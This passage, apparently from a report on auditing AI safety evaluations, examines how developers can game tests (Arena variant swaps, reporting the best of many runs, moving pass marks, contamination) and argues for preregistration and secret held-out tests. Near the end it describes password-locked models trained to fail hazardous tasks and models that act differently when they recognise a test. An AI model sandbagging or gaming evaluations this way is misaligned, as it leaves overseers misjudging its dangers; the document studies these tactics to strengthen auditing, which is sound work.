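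Meta's conduct with Llama 4 Maverick was milder. Meta released the model for anyone to download in April 2025, but the "Llama 4 Maverick" that soon appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena was a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta partly disclosed this. The entry's full name included "Experimental", and Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in its launch announcement. The disclosure was easy to miss, though. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first took the Arena entry for the public model and then corrected himself.

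Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, with the models' answers. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones.

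The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of much else at Meta, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta itself admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

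*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the emissions term "defeat device" to both the Volkswagen and Maverick cases. Under its definition, a defeat device must detect the test, change the system's behaviour without disclosing it, and produce a better result than normal use would. Maverick fits this definition loosely, because Meta did not fully conceal the change. Volkswagen also built the switch into every car, whereas Meta gave one model to the Arena and another to the public. An auditor can expose a swap like Meta's by checking whether the tested and released models are identical. That check would miss a switch like Volkswagen's, which is present in both, so the auditor has to test the model under conditions that resemble ordinary use.

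### Repeating runs and reporting the best

Chatbot Arena also let developers test unreleased models privately, and it published results only for models that became publicly available. Cohere, a competitor of Meta, complained to the organisers in November 2024 that one of its models was appearing in too few votes. In the discussions that followed, it learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, then collected a sample of Arena votes between January and March 2025. On the main site, they found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

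To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise if it may keep the higher score. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Arena estimates a smaller advantage, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but it is weaker evidence because they describe the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50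 points from 20 variants in another, and Arena says they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

Arena also denied that its policy was secret, saying that in March 2024 it had published its rules for testing unreleased models and that any developer could use them. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The detailed reply came from Arena, not Meta.

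The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not prove that Meta published the luckiest one. Trying several variants can also be legitimate, because if they really differ and the company releases the one that users prefer, the public gets a better product. With Maverick, however, the public got a different model from the one that had received the score.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a dishonest developer would keep the lowest score instead of the highest. New votes can correct a lucky result in the Arena, but a safety test usually ends before the release decision and isn't repeated. An auditor should ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and compare it with the computing records. Preregistration, which a later section covers, lets the auditor determine how many runs there should have been.

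### Moving the pass mark

The company in the example could report all 52 successes and raise the limit from 20% to 30%. Such a change can have honest reasons, because early thresholds for new tests are often guesses. An auditor should compare the date of the change with the date of the first results, and find out whether the people who set the new limit had seen those results.

If the limit is a description instead of a number, the company may be able to stay within it just by interpreting it generously. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether a model OpenAI was using internally had already met the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold led to the same conclusion. Neither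 had OpenAI's internal test records, so their reading does not prove that the company interpreted the threshold too generously, but the dispute does show that the result can depend heavily on who interprets the wording.

### Limiting time and scope

A company can shorten a test without changing its official length by giving access late or supplying faulty material. Godinot and colleagues mention cases in research on online platforms where companies repeatedly delayed promised data, or supplied data with errors that undermined published studies. An auditor should record when useful access began and what was missing. Plotting successes against time also helps, because if the model was still solving new tasks in the final hours, the score mostly reflects the deadline.

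Limits on scope are harder to notice because everything in the resulting report can be true. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion about a company's risks that results from treating one part of its work as representative of the whole. A dishonest developer can encourage this mistake by choosing what the auditor sees, though an honest auditor can also make it unaided. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways it happens.

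**Portfolio blindness** means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A developer may also have research models, previews for business partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Neither article accuses a developer of faking evidence. But if the sources and researchers are right, an accurate audit of the public product could miss the company's most dangerous models. The auditor needs a full list of models, checked against the company's computing use.

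**Configuration drift** occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The company may give the model a new tool, loosen a filter, rewrite its standing instructions or send some users' questions to a different model. A test of hacking ability without web access is weak evidence about the product if the company later turns on web access. Godinot and colleagues note a similar problem in a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, where the algorithm changed without notice during the research. Auditors should record the exact configuration they tested and state which changes would make their conclusions out of date.

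**A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe.** A model may refuse to plan an attack when a user asks for one in a single conversation, but still carry one out if a program splits the work into innocent-looking steps and gives the model tools to do them. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong outside controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low. Auditors therefore have to test the whole system on long tasks, with the tools and controls it has in practice.

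**Mismatched security boundaries** arise when a company protects its product better than its trade secrets. It may have strong login checks, usage limits and abuse monitoring but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected system. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards, and its high refusal scores would no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. An audit of the public interface would not reveal this weakness, so auditors also have to examine where the company trains and stores its models.

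### Withholding or softening findings

The people who write and approve the final report can still change what readers learn. They might leave out a bad result, delay it until after the launch, or describe a model that exceeded the limit as one that "showed some progress". Brundage and colleagues point out that people can seldom tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. An auditor should compare the drafts with the published text and ask why each deletion was made. Outside evaluators also face pressure over access and wording, which a later section examines.

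After the road study appeared, Volkswagen employees gave regulators test results and presentations that pointed to mechanical faults. The company also pleaded guilty to an obstruction charge over the destruction of documents. An auditor who relied on Volkswagen's paperwork would have been using a record that the company had already tampered with.

### How far these cases carry over to catastrophic risk

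The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel in one respect, because the company spent years falsifying evidence that it legally needed to sell its cars. The Ad Library case also involved a company trying to influence regulators, although the harm in question was financial fraud. The disputes over Chatbot Arena, a commercial ranking with loose rules, show a willingness to exploit those rules but not to lie about mass casualties. The Llama 4 and Ad Library cases both involve Meta, so those cases are little help in judging other developers.

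As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or leaked document appears to have shown that a frontier developer falsified evidence about catastrophic risk. There also seems to be no proven case of a developer deliberately weakening elicitation, cutting a test short or suppressing a finding to make a model look safe.

The closest case is an allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing the model without them. The law also forbids misleading statements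 about compliance.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread its framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. A clarification published on launch day deserves scrutiny, because by then the company knows which reading would suit it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* classes the episode as evasion of the rules, but the Midas Project is a campaign group. If the group is right, OpenAI broke a promise about safeguards but did not fake a test result.

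The absence of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers have been honest, because fraud of this kind would be harder to discover than the cases above. Researchers could test a Volkswagen on the road, and anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the Arena's version. Even so, Volkswagen had been selling the cars for several years before the road study appeared. Outsiders can seldom check a low score for hacking or biology without the developer's help. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the rule and an account of what it had done. If a developer reported 38 successes instead of 52, nothing in its public documents would contradict it.

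## Preregistration of safety evaluations

Many of these manipulations work because the company can choose the test, the pass mark or the run to report after seeing some results. Preregistration removes that choice. Before the test, the evaluator writes down what it will do, how it will analyse the results and what will count as a pass. It then deposits a dated copy of the plan that it cannot change, so that readers can later compare the plan with the report.

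*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) explains that scientists often preregister studies on a public website such as the Open Science Framework, which dates each plan and can keep it hidden until the researchers release it. A private record is much weaker. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with policies, the researchers wrote their predictions into their analysis code before the runs. They declined to call this a registration because no third party could verify that the predictions had stayed the same.

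Publishing the method afterwards isn't preregistration. A system card may describe a test in full, but readers still can't tell how many other tests the company tried first. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) makes the same point about published code. Other people can rerun it and get the same numbers, but they won't see the prompts, models and settings the researcher tried and dropped.

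A registered report goes further than preregistration. Reviewers assess the plan before the data exist and can demand changes, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results. The equivalent for a safety test would be an outside panel that approves the plan and controls publication of the result.

### What a safety plan has to fix

The company with the 200 hazardous tasks could register a plan like this:

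| What the plan fixes | Possible entry | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release candidate, with its safeguards off | Test a weaker version |
| Tasks | All 200, listed or sealed | Drop tasks that the model solved |
| Elicitation effort | Tools, computing budget, staff time spent on prompts, and at least two hours per attempt | Stop every attempt after one hour |
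| Number of attempts | One attempt per task, in a single run | Repeat the run and report the best |
| Grading | Who grades, and how they treat refusals, crashes and partial solutions | Strike out doubtful successes |
| Pass mark | 39 successes or fewer | Raise the limit to 30% |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when the model has attempted every task | Stop early while the score is low |
| Decision | With 40 or more successes, no release without stronger safeguards | Release the model anyway |

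Small omissions can matter. For example, Astra's tacit-knowledge score was above or below the pass mark depending on how refusals were treated. Vaccaro showed how much such choices can change a result by simulating an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro varied the model, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers to get 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse.

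*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, would have evaluators register the protocol, thresholds and decision rules once the test is ready but before they run it. Elicitation is the hardest part to specify that early, because evaluators find good prompts by working with the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute settled the rules for elicitation in advance and left the final prompts and settings open. It also tuned its prompts on different tasks from the ones it scored. This approach is sensible for an honest evaluator, but a dishonest one could follow the rules half-heartedly, so the plan should also specify how much work the evaluator will put into elicitation.

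### Counting every run

If the company runs the 200-task test 20 times and reports the best result, its chance of a lucky pass rises from 2% to about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). This assumes that luck affects each run independently. If the model solves the same tasks every time, the company gains less from repeating the test and would also have to vary the prompts or tools.

Horton and colleagues doubted in 2023 that preregistration had much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro quotes this objection and replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying one version after another. Tests of dangerous abilities cost more than a dollar, but not enough to deter a company from repeating them. It typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the Zero Energy network, so 20 runs at that price would cost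 about $3,400.

A plan can allow several runs if it corrects for the extra chances of passing by luck. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking the work of AI research agents, sets a total allowance for false results in advance. Every audit that starts uses up part of the allowance, even if it crashes. In the example, a plan that permits 20 runs would have to lower the limit for each from 39 successes to 33 to keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at about 2%. A bad run that the company abandoned would still count as one of the 20, provided that somebody outside the company can keep track of the runs.

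### Why the plan needs a minimum effort

A company can also register a weak test, carry it out exactly as planned, report the results truthfully and still miss a danger. Suppose a model succeeds at a hazardous task in 5% of attempts. Twenty independent attempts will show no success 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while 60 attempts will show none about 5% of the time.

A drug company that recruits too few patients will probably fail to show that its drug works, so it has a reason to run a large trial. An AI developer trying to show that its system is safe has the opposite incentive, because the less it tests, the less likely it is to find a problem. A safety claim therefore needs a registered minimum amount of testing, and someone other than the developer should set it.

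One remedy is to apply the pass mark to the highest success rate consistent with the data. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no successes in 60 attempts, that upper limit falls to 5%. Under this rule, a test with too few attempts fails even if none of them succeed.

Rarer behaviours require far more testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 prompts to reduce the chance of missing a harmful behaviour to below 5% if it occurs once in 100 prompts. The number rises to 2,995 for one in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. The trials also have to be independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run only one trial, so a plan that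 counts 100 overstates the strength of the test.

Kaur recommends a positive control to check that the method can bring out the ability at all. This means trying the same procedure on a model that certainly has the ability and reporting how often it succeeds. Suppose a procedure gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model. If the procedure instead gets a harmful result from 85% of acceptable models, even five clean results in a row are only about 7.6 times as likely from an acceptable one.

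A positive control can expose a half-hearted procedure before the real test begins, but not a model that the developer has trained to fail, because the procedure would still work on the control. Kaur raises a similar concern about models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

### PREP-Eval and changes of plan

Carro and colleagues offer the most detailed instructions for preregistering an AI evaluation. Their protocol has six phases:

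1. Define the purpose of the evaluation, what it will measure and what would count as success.
2. Choose and justify the methods, including the analysis.
3. Write a project plan, ask others to review it, and register it.
4. Prepare the experiment, run pilots, and collect the data.
5. Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, review the process, and file a final report beside the original plan.

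Plans often have to change, for example because a pilot reveals a faulty dataset. PREP-Eval lets evaluators return to an earlier phase if they document what they changed, and the final report must explain every departure from the registered plan. The original plan stays on file, so readers can judge how far the evaluation differed from it.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, preregistered a plan to exclude empty answers but scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful in its main analysis. Its table of deviations discloses the change and reports that, under the original rule, five of the six models showed a statistically significant problem and GPT-5.2 did not. Without the registered plan, a reader would have had no reason to ask about empty answers.

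PREP-Eval is less suited to dishonest developers, who were not the main users its designers had in mind. The registration can be private, and evaluators may deviate from it if they explain the deviations clearly, which a company trying to evade the rules can easily do. A stricter version for safety tests would base the verdict on the registered analysis and report any revised analysis beside it. Carro and colleagues also don't cover how to get from results to a release decision, and they advise against using the protocol on very short timelines. Outside evaluators often have to work on such timelines, as the AI Security Institute did with Astra.

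### Declaring the assumptions

A precise plan can still test the wrong thing. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail to cause real harm, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. If all 200 tasks in the example involved writing new attack software, the second assumption would be doubtful, because a model could fail them all and still break into a network with stolen passwords.

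Developers also use today's tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities, or whether there will be one.

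They consider some of the assumptions defensible when the worry is misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts on real attackers and give themselves advantages the public won't have, such as the ability to train the model further. But they see no current way to show that elicitation was complete for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative.

Under their proposal, a regulator could halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. In high-risk cases, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Given the proposers' view of the evidence, a strict regulator would have to stop much of today's frontier development. People who think the danger is great may accept this. Others will expect regulators under commercial pressure to begin accepting weak justifications, in which case the proposal would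 produce little more than paperwork.

The proposal would still constrain a dishonest developer, which would have to explain why a model's failure at a task should be reassuring. The developer should also have to declare its assumptions in the registered plan, since it has an incentive to find its own test convincing once the model passes. But reviewers would need to know a lot about the model to challenge a false justification, and most of that information would come from the developer.

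### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Some of the most striking evidence for preregistration comes from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

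None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all of the later ones were. The later researchers had to name their main outcome in advance, and 12 of their 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials might have looked like successes.

This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from picking their best result, but it doesn't prove it. The earlier trials were all unregistered and the later ones all registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over the same period. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling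 since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test, and journals were also demanding fuller reports.

According to Vaccaro, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but Kaplan and Irvin's tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before then, so many of those 18 must have registered when they were already under way. Registering midway through a trial is not the same as registering before the first patient enrolls, even though the researcher may still be unable to see which treatment is doing better.

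Psychology had a similar problem with results that were too good. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions. Vaccaro also cites Scheel and colleagues (2021), among others, as early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The comparison is suggestive, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful, or test riskier ideas, than those who don't.

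Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. It counted a changed outcome as correct if the article disclosed the change. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The researchers did not judge whether each discrepancy affected the result, so these figures don't show that 58 conclusions were wrong.

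The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that these articles broke. Each check took between one and seven hours, even though the plans and results were public. A registry for AI safety tests would therefore need people with the time to make these comparisons and the power to publish what they find.

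### What a dishonest company can still do

The easiest way to defeat preregistration is to run the test first and register it afterwards. The company could privately try many sets of tools, find one that gives 17%, then register that setup and follow the plan faithfully. Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose their pilot runs and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, but notes that dishonest researchers can lie. Carro and colleagues suggest a better obstacle, which is to let a reviewer demand changes to the submitted plan. After even a small change, results that the company has already collected will no longer match the plan.

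A developer has its model for months before release, whereas the AI Security Institute described finishing its plan before it received the model. An outside evaluator that does this can't fit its plan to results from earlier private tests, although the developer may still have rehearsed similar tasks.

Registering a vague plan does little to constrain the company. For example, "We will test hacking ability using appropriate tools" would permit almost any of the manipulations above. A reviewer can check whether two teams following the plan independently would run the same test and reach the same verdict. A precise test can still be badly chosen, and to catch that the reviewer has to challenge the assumptions behind it.

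Preregistration also can't stop a company from inventing data. If the model solves 52 tasks and the company reports 38, the plan may even make the false number look more respectable. But registration can turn some selective reporting into outright lying. A company that had promised nothing could publish its most favorable run and say truthfully that the model scored 17%. If it had registered a single run, it would have to break that commitment and hide the other runs, which employees or computing records could reveal.

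Honest evaluators worry that a fixed plan will make them ignore surprises. Astra's break-in to the official browser release, for instance, came from a follow-up that OpenAI's experts added partway through. Vaccaro proposes allowing unplanned work, labeling it as exploratory, and confirming it in a new registered study. Safety tests need a rule that treats unplanned successes and failures differently. An unplanned success can show at once that a model is dangerous, so the developer should act on it without waiting for a new study, but an unplanned failure should never overturn a registered finding of danger.

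### Who preregisters safety tests

The closest public example comes from the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

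The team registered the trial before participants began, and the statistical plan later, before learning who was in which group. After eight weeks, 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without had completed the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI might raise success about 1.4-fold, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the researchers had named their main outcome in advance, they reported the null result first and labelled the pooled estimate as post hoc.

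Even this careful trial shows why registration can't replace adequate effort. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cited the main result as proof of safety would mislead readers, even though that result was the plan's primary outcome. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the study ended. They disclosed the change and made it before they could see the group assignments, but if a company did the same in its own trial, outsiders would have to take its word that staff couldn't see them.

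The AI Security Institute has described the most developed practice among government bodies. In 2024 it said that it wrote, reviewed and approved its experiments and a draft of the report before receiving a model, and that this amounted to preregistration. Its main aims were to save time and improve quality. The process it described was internal, with no public register. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute's summary of the first joint guidance from an international network of government institutes, covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, elicitation and record-keeping, but not preregistration.

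No frontier developer appears to have publicly preregistered a dangerous-capability evaluation by early December 2026. Some publish thresholds in their safety frameworks before testing a model, but thresholds alone don't specify the tasks, effort or number of runs. Carro and colleagues reviewed recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies had chosen their tests or whether they had run others that they didn't report.

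## Secret held-out tests

If a registered plan lists all 200 hazardous tasks, the company can't drop any of them, but it can see which tasks to train its model to fail. The usual remedy is a held-out test, made of material the developer has not seen and so cannot train on.

Evaluators differ in how much they hide. If they hide only the questions, the developer can still train its model on similar ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, but their subject, software engineering, is public. If evaluators also hide the topics, the developer doesn't know whether its model will face, say, a stolen password or a flaw in a browser, and has to prepare for both. Evaluators can also hide that a test is taking place, so that neither the developer nor the model can change its behaviour in response. The researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions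 on ordinary roads did roughly this, because the car's software couldn't detect from the drive that anyone was measuring.

### Contamination

Contamination means test items have entered a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, including published tests. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test. Chivers reported in Semafor that the answers to a cybersecurity test were freely available online while Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was taking it.

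*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains some of the latest measurements of test leakage. The researchers studied four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original.

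| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items, HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaked items, OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Leaked items, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

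Baidu's ERNIE model falls from first place to last after the adjustment. One of the problems it recited included a typing error from the original. The adjusted scores can understate a model's ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. But the leak rates may be too low, because a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it.

To measure the effect of contamination, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of a test with 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them. This suggests that evaluators could check for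 contamination by making similar changes to a test, but the largest model had only 344 million parameters, and a bigger one might learn something more general from the same copies.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also trained the model on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which it had not seen. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. Hiding some of the questions therefore gives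 weak protection if the developer has many others written by the same method.

A developer can get a similar advantage without any test items by writing its own practice tasks, copying the test's answer format and guessing what the graders reward. No filter can catch this, because the training data contains nothing from the test. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since practising programming tasks can make a model better at programming. One way to look for it is to alter familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the tasks were altered, although some of the altered tasks may simply have been harder.

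They also repeated an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, checking whether the model could state grading rules that nobody had given it. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to do so on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor. In a musical harmony exercise, it listed the four vocal ranges the graders would check. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so this could have been a good guess. Schaeffer and Räuker's own result is harder to explain as guessing, because when they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model still followed the hidden rule.

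Contamination also affects the leading developers' models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks in that programming test. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it also reports that frontier models' pass rate on that test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but outsiders can't easily tell how much because the tasks are public.

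### A game between evaluator and developer

Secrecy can keep scores accurate, and *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can also change what a developer chooses to build. The paper models testing as a game between an evaluator, who wants models that perform well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants the highest published score. Each task in a large set of possible tasks, F, has a weight, μ, for how much it matters. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, but it does not know which ones the evaluator has.

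The players move in this order:

1. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer studies these rules and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer knows at step 2 exactly what will count and gains nothing from performance on anything else. It will therefore choose a model that is slightly better on the published tasks, even if that model is much worse on an important task outside them. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator doesn't know every task, a fixed published test can lead the developer to choose a model that isn't the best for society. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every published test has this effect.

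If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer does best by choosing the model with the highest average performance on the tasks it thinks the evaluator might draw, weighted by their likelihood. If the developer suspects that the collection includes a test of some skill, it has a reason to train that skill, even if no such test exists. Random selection can therefore encourage the developer to train skills that the evaluator never thought of, but only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

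Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose, compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any single task. π represents the developer's beliefs about which tasks the evaluator has, and μ represents how much each task matters to society. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of π's weight that would have to move to turn π into μ. If π and μ match, the loss is zero. If 10% of the weight is in the wrong place, the loss is at most 0.4B. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is useful only when less than a quarter of the weight is in the wrong place.

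The researchers tested this in a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to a large knowledge test. The simulation had 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, only four of which the evaluator could test. A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result under random selection, but never did with a published test, however many tasks the evaluator published.

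### How the secret wears out

Each round of testing teaches the developer something about the collection. If the evaluator never changes the collection and the developer sees every task drawn, the limit on the loss after m tasks becomes:

loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of possible tasks. The formula assumes that the developer starts with the right beliefs and gives them as much weight as |F| observed tasks. A developer that revised these beliefs faster would weaken the guarantee sooner.

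With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit rises like this:

| Round | Tasks revealed so far | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08B |
| 5 | 100 | 0.36B |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67B |
| 16 | 320 | 0.97B |
| 17 | 340 | 1.01B |

From round 17 the guarantee is empty, because the loss could never exceed B anyway. The test may still work well after that, since the formula only gives an upper limit. The limit is also looser than necessary. A slightly tighter proof replaces 4B with 2B, so the guarantee doesn't become empty until round 50.

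Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the score less reliable. With five tasks per round, the original guarantee would last until round 67. The company's model solves 26% of hazardous tasks, but the typical error in its score would be about 20 percentage points with five tasks and 10 points with 20, so neither test could reliably show that the model exceeds the 20% limit. A 200-task test would reduce the error to about three points, but revealing 200 tasks per round would make the guarantee meaningless by the second round.

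Truong and colleagues' solution is to keep changing the collection. The evaluator uses user complaints, incident reports and coverage checks to find important tasks that are missing, and adding them makes the developer's knowledge of earlier rounds outdated. In their simulation, the loss kept growing when the collection stayed the same, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator updated it. The evaluator can also publish only the score. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers will still see the questions unless the two sides arrange a blinded run.

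### When the developer wants a low score

The developer in this game wants a high score, but a company facing a dangerous-capability evaluation wants a low one. Truong and colleagues don't analyse that case, and only part of their argument applies to it.

Random selection still helps if the company tries to pass by removing abilities from its model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. A less scrupulous developer that knew a test would cover only browser exploits could suppress that skill and leave the model's other hacking skills alone. If it didn't know the topics, it would have to reduce all of the model's hacking skills, which is what the evaluator wants.

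But a company can also get a low score without knowing anything about the questions. It can train the model to fail any task that looks hazardous unless the prompt contains a password, or it can give the evaluator a weaker copy of the model.

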